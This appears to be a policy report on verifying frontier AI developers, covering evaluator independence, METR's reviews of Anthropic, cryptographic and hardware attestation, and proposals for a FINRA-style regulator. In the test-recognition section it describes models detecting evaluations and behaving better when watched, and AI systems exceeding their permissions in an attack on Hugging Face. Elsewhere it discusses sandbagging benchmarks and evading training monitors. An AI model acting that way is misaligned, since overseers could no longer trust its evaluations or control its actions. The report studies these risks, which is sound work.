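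Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company that might sell itself to its client has a stronger financial reason to please that client than an audit fee would give it.

Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, a consulting firm it has also hired to evaluate its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says the money should come from a pooled fund or the government. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Andersen similarly had other business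 with Enron, and earned more from it than from the audit.

The nonprofits have mostly avoided the conflict of interest that fees create, but they still depend on the companies for access, without which they have nothing to report. Transluce's larger assessment in 2027, for example, will need OpenAI's cooperation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of those staff.

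### What the evaluators have published

METR's record so far is better than these conflicts suggest. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

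In October METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk assessment, on models acting against their developers' intentions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. According to 春夏冬, METR also wrote that the unpublished evidence made some risks look higher, and Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, than the public version suggested.

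The most ambitious study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

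Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't check it or examine the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

METR could at least disclose that the redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on them. Its access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it believed. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's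 own early warning threshold.

None of these reports shows how the terms that Anthropic announced in October work in practice. Anthropic could still block publication of the October review, although it did not. It could redact any non-public information from the two November reports, not just agreed categories. Apollo and Transluce have not yet had time to finish their work at OpenAI.

The stakes in METR's reviews of Anthropic have also been fairly low. METR has criticized Anthropic's reasoning and safeguards, but each time it has agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It has not yet had to report that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use. Moody's and Andersen probably also looked independent before honest judgments threatened their income.

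### AVERI's levels of assurance

An "independent assessment" can mean six weeks with selected records or several months inside the company. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that promotes auditing of frontier AI, has proposed a four-level scale to distinguish such assessments (Brundage et al., 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). The levels depend broadly on how much an auditor can see, for how long, and how much it has to take on trust.

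At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Most outside testing today is close to this. At higher levels, auditors examine the whole organization and check more of its statements themselves. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Governments might need that much confidence before signing a treaty limiting AI.

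Transluce's pilot looks like level 1. METR's position inside Anthropic is probably higher, but METR still gets much of its information from Anthropic's employees and records, so it is far from level 4.

The scale would help a customer or regulator avoid paying for a superficial audit with an impressive name, but it can't make an auditor honest. A developer could hire a friendly auditor to do a thorough inspection and then soften the findings in the report.

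### Which remedies have the best evidence

Re-checks, in which a second organization repeats the verifier's work, have the strongest support. They were part of the package in Gujarat, and Lamoreaux's study suggests that accountants do better work when a public inspector might look at it. The re-checker has to choose cases that the verifier can't predict, and needs access to the original evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a system for re-checks.

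Pooled funding comes next, and the evidence from Gujarat and the history of bond ratings both support it. If developers contribute voluntarily, however, the largest contributor could still threaten to withdraw. The PCAOB's compulsory fee shows that governments can collect the money. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

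The only evidence for random assignment comes from Gujarat, but the logic is strong, because a verifier can't win more business by being lenient. Pooled funding without random assignment would be much weaker, because the developer would still choose which verifier received the money, even if it no longer paid the verifier directly.

The case for publication rights rests on a few examples, including METR's. These rights make it harder for a developer to suppress unfavorable findings, but they can't stop a verifier from softening its own report to keep its access.

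Support for rotating auditors is mixed. A new auditor has less of a relationship to protect but knows less about the client. That drawback is probably serious at a frontier developer, where an evaluator may need months to understand how the company trains and monitors its models. Rotating individual staff would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organization.

Liability looks least effective for the current evaluators. Arthur Andersen risked ruinous lawsuits if its audits were bad, yet its audits still failed to protect Enron's investors. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could pay only a tiny fraction of the damage from an AI disaster, so liability would give it too little incentive to be careful, as Shavell argued about companies with too few assets. The threat of a lawsuit might instead persuade the most careful evaluators to leave the field. Insurers are a different case because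 they would have much more money at stake.

### Too few evaluators to choose from

Developers can reasonably object that random assignment needs a large supply of competent verifiers. Unlike measuring soot, evaluating a frontier model is not a routine job. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly "audit" the risk of losing control of AI yet, because researchers have no settled way to measure it. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject.

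The same few organizations also keep appearing as verifiers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assesses the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR is the only organization that can do a certain job, choosing the verifier at random makes no difference. And if random choice assigns a biologist to examine software that monitors AI agents, the result may be worse than letting the developer choose.

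A larger pool of evaluators might still be less varied than it looks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains that many evaluators share board members, former employers and donors worried about catastrophic AI risks. Such donors seem unlikely to want evaluators to be lenient with AI companies, so these ties create a different incentive from a developer's fee. But they could lead evaluators to look hard for some dangers and neglect others, and random assignment would not correct a bias that all evaluators share.

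The shortage is a much weaker objection to re-checks. METR's eleven-week study took about 27 person-weeks of work. A second team that re-examined a quarter of the evidence might need about seven, plus time to learn how the company works. The developer could keep its specialist evaluator, while someone else chose the second team at random from qualified people at universities, government institutes and other evaluators. Anthropic already keeps METR's embedded team separate from METR's other staff to prevent leaks, and a second team could work under the same rules.

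Having a second evaluator review even a few findings would give the first a reason to be careful. It would also show how often competent evaluators disagree, which nobody knows yet. If two teams with the same evidence regularly reach different conclusions, developers can shop for a favorable opinion without anyone being dishonest.

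## What can be proved technically about an AI developer

Cryptography and special hardware can establish facts such as which model evaluators tested and what score it got, without anyone taking the developer's word. Competent evaluators may still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The same tools can also produce an impressive certificate for a fact that matters little, so it is important to know exactly what each tool proves.

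### The building blocks

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of digits that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one number in a model changes the fingerprint completely, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills about 2 terabytes and takes about 17 minutes to hash at 2 gigabytes a second. A developer that publishes the fingerprint commits itself to the model without revealing it. An auditor who sees the model a year later can check that it is the same one.

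A digital signature is computed from a file and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed that exact file, but the file may still contain lies.

A tamper-evident log, like the public logs of website certificates, uses cryptographic fingerprints to expose any change to an old entry, but it can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

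Secure hardware keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter them. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. In remote attestation, the machine sends the signed hash to someone elsewhere, who compares it with the hash of software they have already inspected. The exchange took about 1.2 seconds in tests described in *EnclaveX* (2026).

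Confidential computing used to slow AI models considerably, but it no longer has to. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on a machine with eight B200 chips. With it, well-configured models ran about 1 to 3 percent slower, and training ran 10 to 13 percent slower. Poor configurations caused slowdowns of 30 to 40 percent. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports small slowdowns, under 7 percent for a small model and almost nothing for a larger one.

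Asad and Grunseid measured speed, not security, and used only one machine, whereas frontier training runs use thousands of chips across many machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that secure hardware suits small, bounded checks better than whole training runs. That conclusion still seems right, although the paper's claim that the protection works on only one AI chip at a time is out of date.

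Relying on the signed report means trusting the chip's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the report's value also depends on an up-to-date list of approved software. People with physical access have broken secure hardware, which is a serious weakness when the developer being checked owns the building that houses it.

A developer can make a zero-knowledge proof without a special chip. Software takes a calculation and its private inputs, such as a model's parameters, and produces a short file that anyone can use to check that the calculation gives the stated result, without seeing the private inputs. To make the proof, the software rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to every intermediate number. It must then answer random challenges, and if the developer had cheated, at least one answer would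 almost certainly be wrong. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one such method, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one can be very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. The fastest that Xia and colleagues list, a vendor's system for a 31-billion-parameter model, handles 53 tokens a second, or 2,000 in about 38 seconds. They warn that the systems have different levels of security and are not directly comparable. Still, the usual objection that these proofs are too slow to be practical may soon be out of date.

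| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Whom the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A file | A fingerprint | Minutes for a very large model | Nobody, if the algorithm is sound |
| Signature | A file and a private key | A mark that anyone can check | A fraction of a second | The signer, to keep the key secret |
| Tamper-evident log | Entries, in order | A record that nobody can secretly rewrite | Very little | Outsiders who keep old fingerprints |
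| Secure hardware | A program, a model and data | A result and a signed report on the program | 1–3% for running a model, 10–13% for training on one machine | The chip's maker and whoever can reach the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation and private inputs | A result and a short proof | From seconds to days for one answer | Whoever wrote the equations |

### Proving a score on a secret test

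Suppose a developer wants to prove how its model did on a confidential safety test. The auditor won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. The developer won't hand over the model, because someone might steal it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that lets both keep their secrets:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test. For example, it might consist of 500 requests for dangerous help and a program that marks the answers.
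2. A secure machine starts up and creates a new pair of keys. Its chip signs a report containing the public key and the fingerprint of the machine's software. The software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm the fingerprint.
3. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this machine can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
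4. The machine hashes the model and the test. It runs them in a sealed-off area, so that neither can interfere with the rest of the software. Suppose the model gives dangerous help four times.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the software, the model and the test to the score of 4 out of 500. The machine publishes the statement in a tamper-evident log and shuts down.

The signature proves that this software ran this test on this model and produced this score. If the hardware is sound, neither the developer nor the auditor could have changed the result.

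Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and secure machines rented from Amazon. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar machines without the protection and $0.12 on an AI chip. Using ordinary processors made the test about 22 times as expensive, and the protection slightly more than doubled that cost. Asad and Grunseid ran models of up to 397 billion parameters on a single machine, and their results suggest that an audit on newer chips would cost only slightly more than an unprotected test.

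The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model running with different settings. The procedure can produce a signed statement that one model is a compressed version of another. But this proves only that the compression took place, and the two models may still behave differently on a safety test.

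### What the signature leaves open

The test may measure danger poorly, because its questions might cover the wrong subjects or the marking program might miss a harmful answer phrased in an unusual way. It may also be too small. A model that passes all 500 questions could still fail up to 0.6 percent of similar requests (at 95 percent confidence), or 6,000 in every million.

The developer may also have left out other models. If it trained ten versions and submitted only the safest, the signature would be just as valid. Or it could submit slightly different versions until one passed. If each had a 20 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one of ten would pass 89 percent of the time. The auditor can count repeated attempts because it has to supply the test for each one, but it can't detect models that the developer never submitted.

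Finally, the developer may offer its customers a different model from the one it tested. A further stage of the procedure guards against this. A secure machine answers customers' questions and loads only models whose fingerprints are in the log, and each answer comes with its own signed statement. This works only if the developer serves its customers from secure machines.

### Is this the model that customers get?

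The model name a service advertises is weak evidence of which model it actually runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match those of the original model. A service can save money by using a smaller or more compressed model without telling customers.

Developers also change their own systems, usually for ordinary reasons. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and found that none of the names, including those with a fixed date, referred to a system stable enough for a safety finding to keep applying to it. The software around the model, including its instructions, filters and tools, can also change,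 and any of these changes can affect safety.

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't reach the model it wants to test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some of Anthropic's apps sent prompts flagged by the company's filters to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The programming app recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators who didn't search the log could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

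Comparing answers is hard because tiny rounding differences can change what a model writes. In one experiment, running the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even with random choice turned off. Karvonen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by having the provider and the checker use the same random numbers when choosing each token. More than 98 percent of tokens then match if both are running the same model. Their method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, and it adds no overhead for the provider.

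However, the checker needs its own copy of the model. Anyone can download an open model, but the developer of a closed one would have to give a copy to an auditor or put one on a secure machine.

A developer can also prove only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. The lighter method committed to the calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then revealed the values along a path through the network. Its proofs were larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, but still smaller than many photographs.

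Serving customers from secure machines looks like the most practical solution for closed models, since it slows the models by only a few percent. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none offered this through its ordinary model interface, which Ansari attributes to product decisions rather than missing technology.

### Proofs about training

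A developer might want to prove that it never trained a model on a test's questions, or that it used only the data it declared. The strictest method is a zero-knowledge proof of every training step. Xia and colleagues report that, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning (extra training) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times longer than running the step. At three minutes each, 10,000 steps would take about three weeks to prove.

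Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have a much cheaper method. Their software records fingerprints of the model and its data at each step and signs them into a log. It then repeats a random sample of steps to see whether they give the recorded results. In simplified form, if the developer falsifies k steps and the software repeats a share p of all steps, the chance of missing every false one is

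(1 − p)ᵏ

If the software repeats 1 percent of the steps and the developer falsifies 300, the chance that it misses all 300 is about 5 percent. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the method increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. Someone with the log can also check whether a particular text was in the training data.

This fast version relies on signing software that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it. The assumption may be reasonable for their leaderboard, where researchers compete mainly for prestige, but it is much less safe for a company with billions of dollars at stake.

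It may be easier to prove what a finished model does than how the developer made it. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor chooses the kind of test and the developer commits to a model. The auditor picks the questions only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then provides a zero-knowledge proof of the score. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens of text took 131 seconds. If each of 500 test questions needed one such proof, the whole test would take about 18 hours, which is acceptable for an annual audit.

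### Accounting for every chip

Neither a signed score nor a signed training log can show that a developer has no other models. For that, someone has to account for all of its computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud company could use for each customer:

operations = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

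Suppose a cloud customer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips run at 40 percent of that speed. The training takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold beyond which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But if the customer divided the work equally among four cloud companies, each would see only about 0.8 × 10²⁵, so the companies would have to share their records to find that the total exceeded the threshold.

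*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer produce a signed receipt for every job its chips ran, without revealing private details. If the receipts account for the data centers' full capacity and none is for a forbidden training run, no chips were free for a secret one.

Receipts can be useful even if they don't account for every chip-hour. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the receipts and proven idle time cover all but 300,000 of them. At the speeds above, the missing hours allow about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 4 percent of the EU threshold. The developer could have hidden a small experiment in that time, but not a training run above the threshold. It could still spread a larger run over many months, so an auditor would have to add up the missing hours from each month.

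This proposal relies on chips that can produce trustworthy receipts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests monitoring the data center's external connection instead. An inspector's device would hash and timestamp everything that passed in or out. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic.

Measuring a data center's electricity use gives an independent check on whether it is training AI. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, which produces a repeating pattern in the power it draws. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's power use. Their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best of eight hiding strategies evaded detection in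 up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method detected at least 87 percent of those runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, hiding training this way also required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that looks for hidden training by measuring the electric current supplied to AI chips. In tests on real chips, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work, so a large data center would need a quick way to dismiss false alarms. The more serious weakness is that the monitor must first learn from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm.

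All of these methods also need a full list of the developer's computers. A meter can't detect a training run in a building that the inspector doesn't know about.

### Who gives an attestation its meaning?

Ansari rated 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use under each of four arrangements. Only three of the 80 ratings are "blocked", all for technical proofs under industry self-regulation: running models in secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers, and hardware-signed certificates for each answer. Ansari argues that an independent body has to give the attestation meaning, and no such body exists when the companies being checked are the only ones setting standards.

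Anyone can check the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof, but someone still has to decide which test the proof should cover, which fingerprints belong to approved software, and what score is good enough. If developers make all of these decisions, they can produce valid proofs that they have passed an easy test.

The result depends partly on Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which excludes any independent certifier. Ansari accepts that an industry group with accredited laboratories or outside auditors might get a better rating. Browser makers' control over website certificates shows that the independent body doesn't have to be a government agency.

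Developers still have work to do before technical proof can matter in practice. Ansari found that companies offered tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results. Ansari also found no method that would be adequate against a state-level operator determined to cheat.

### Models that recognize a test

A signed score describes how a model behaved during the test, which may differ from how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 4 percent of real conversations, but detects half of its tests and always refuses in those. The measured rate will be 2 percent. If it detects every test, the measured rate will be zero, and the chip's signature on that score will still be valid.

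AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Judging by its internal activity, the model also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behavior had so far been modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely.

A perfect score on a safety test can be hard to interpret. After its AI systems attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, discusses what appears to be the same test and points out that Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded in at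 least half of the runs. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognized that it was being tested.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an acknowledgment that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Evaluators can't simply adjust the score for this. OpenAI researchers found that a model's reasoning about grading could be so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model may also recognize a safety test but wrongly guess that the graders want it to follow dangerous instructions, which would make it look less safe than it is.

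### How safe is safe enough?

Even with a perfect test, someone would have to decide whether 4 failures in 500 are acceptable. There is no agreed threshold, and the decision depends on how much harm each failure could do, how many people will use the model, and what they could find without it.

The US government uses a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability to decide which models it asks to examine before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. Because the threshold is secret, a developer could hardly prove to the public that its model is below it.

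Companies mostly state their conclusions about risk in words. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to describe the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. That may be a sensible judgment, but hardware can't verify it. A regulator could turn part of it into a number, such as a maximum failure rate on a specific test. Software could then prove that a model met the limit, though people would still have to choose the test and the limit.

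The table sorts some claims a developer might make. "Provable now" means researchers have shown a working method, not that developers use it.

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the same model that we registered in March." | Provable now | A published fingerprint |
| "This model scored 4 out of 500 on the auditor's secret test." | Provable now, if the model fits on one secure machine | Sound hardware and an honest auditor |
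| "This service is running the open model it advertises." | Provable now, with high confidence | A checker with its own copy of the model |
| "Our customers get the closed model that the auditor tested." | Needs new infrastructure | Secure machines for serving customers, and checks on filters and instructions |
| "We trained this frontier model only on the data we declared." | Needs new infrastructure | Training logs that work across thousands of chips and resist tampering |
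| "We have no undeclared training run above the legal threshold." | Needs new infrastructure | A full list of data centers, with receipts or meters for all of them |
| "We reported every model and every failed test." | Needs new infrastructure | Complete disclosure of computing, and a duty to register models and tests |
| "The test covers the dangers that matter." | Judgment | Experts' knowledge of possible harms |
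| "The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it." | Judgment | Evidence from real use and from inside the model |
| "The model is safe enough to release." | Judgment | Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk |

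## Proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

Even with perfect technical proofs, someone has to choose the safety tests and set the passing score. In 2026, several AI executives and US officials came to favor giving this job to a private, industry-funded body that a federal agency would supervise, much as the SEC supervises FINRA.

### How the idea reached the White House

Thomas (2026) published an early version of the proposal in April, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas argued that competition was making developers less careful, because a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Anthropic had recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, saying it made little sense to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas wanted Congress to make every frontier developer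 join one self-regulatory organization (SRO), so that careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already included every major developer except xAI, could become that organization.

Events in June gave the companies their own reasons to want a settled procedure. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its most powerful models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted.

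On 25 June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, under his own name. He cited FINRA as a model and said the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

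Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, but that Trump had not yet reviewed it. Officials later circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports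 that by September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body of their own.

The idea survives in a weaker form. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for safety and security standards. Clayton has experience supervising an SRO from his time as SEC chair.

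According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. The 120 days run into 2027, so Hassabis will almost certainly miss his target.

Permission from Clayton would give a new body few of FINRA's powers. Thomas thinks legislation is essential to make developers join, make the rules binding and protect members from antitrust suits.

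### Three designs

In July, Thomas published a second, much more detailed design. The table compares it with the plans from Google and Hassabis. Too little is known about Bessent's plan to include it. Bloomberg's sources could not say how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Developers of frontier models, at first those trained with 10²⁶ operations | Developers whose models reach set scores on the body's benchmarks | Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
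| Board | Independent directors and industry | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source members | Two or three more independent governors than industry ones |
| Rule-making | The body, with help from federal experts | The body, with tests updated perhaps every quarter | The body, but the supervisor approves each rule and can write one itself |
| Before release | Developers attest that they followed their own safety framework | Voluntary review for up to 30 days, later a compulsory test | Compulsory tests, including for models used only inside the company |
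| Sanctions | Not specified | Exclusion from the US market, once the test is compulsory | Extra tests and monitoring from the body, suspensions and large fines from the supervisor |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A charge on companies that supply computing |
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another department | The federal government, with no agency named | A new agency in the Commerce Department |

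Google's plan would require the least of developers in its early years. Each developer would write its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had complied. Google's president of global affairs described the audits as voluntary (Walker, 2026). Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. A developer with a lenient framework could pass an honest audit, as chemical companies could under Responsible Care. Google expects auditors to check developers against common standards once the FARO has written some.

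Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they prove "effective and robust", but his essay doesn't give a date or name who would decide. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of a safety research nonprofit, understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily. Bengio still wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met them.

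All three designs focus on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. The objection is fair, but a body that also handled copyright and job losses would have more reasons to fight with its members. INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspector, had a similarly narrow remit, working only on safety.

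### Who has to join?

Google and Thomas would both start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which Google calls a placeholder taken from other regulations. Thomas wrote in July that only a handful of models on the market exceeded it. But Thomas concedes that the number of operations measures the scale of training, not what the resulting model can do. Google accepts that a threshold based only on this number would cover some models that pose little risk and miss others that pose more.

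A developer that trained only models below the threshold could therefore avoid membership, however capable those models were. More efficient training will make this easier. Ball estimated in 2025 that algorithms become about five times as efficient each year. At that rate, a year from now a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a year later with about 4 × 10²⁴.

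Both plans treat the number as temporary and would replace it with a test of what models can do. Hassabis would start with such a test. A test measures danger better, but someone has to run it before knowing whether the rules cover a model. A developer could also avoid the rules by training its model to do badly on the benchmarks. Hassabis expects developers to want to be covered, because he thinks being named a frontier lab will carry prestige. That might persuade a start-up looking for customers, but probably not a company that would lose a month's sales.

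Whoever sets the threshold can also use it against competitors. Existing members might set it low to burden a newcomer or high to exempt their own cheaper models. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks. Thomas would let the supervisor set the threshold and designate companies that had structured themselves to avoid the rules. Giving the supervisor the threshold decision seems clearly better.

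Anthropic has instead proposed financial triggers that apply to the whole company. Spending seems a sensible test of which companies must join, because a company can't hide a $10 billion research budget by using better algorithms. Capability tests could then determine which of its models need the closest examination.

### Can the board resist its own members?

Critics usually object that the industry would capture a body modeled on FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it, and one of its former enforcement chiefs has said that some large firms find its fines cheaper than compliance. Thomas answers that every regulatory scheme risks capture, and proposes to protect against it with a majority of independent governors and a supervisor that can write a rule if the SRO won't.

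The independent majority is weaker than it sounds. If the board has eight independent governors and six from the industry, the industry governors need only two independents to win a vote. Thomas's plan also requires a new independent governor to have the support of most industry governors as well as most sitting independents, so three of the six industry governors could block any candidate known for criticizing AI companies.

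The industry governors could also refuse to fill vacancies. If two independents left and the industry governors rejected every replacement, the board would be split six to six, and the industry could block any new rule. Congress could prevent this fairly easily, for example by letting the supervisor fill any seat that had been empty for 90 days. But the veto would still favor candidates who had never annoyed the companies. Thomas accepts this because independent governors need the industry's respect to be effective. That respect is a real advantage, but it is hard to see why earning it requires a veto.

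The supervisor's power to write rules is the stronger protection. Thomas would give it a combination of two existing agencies' powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's private standards body to propose a rule on a particular subject, and the SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. The AI supervisor could set a deadline for a rule and impose its own if the SRO's proposal was inadequate. Thomas concedes that without this pressure, the SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model implies the same.

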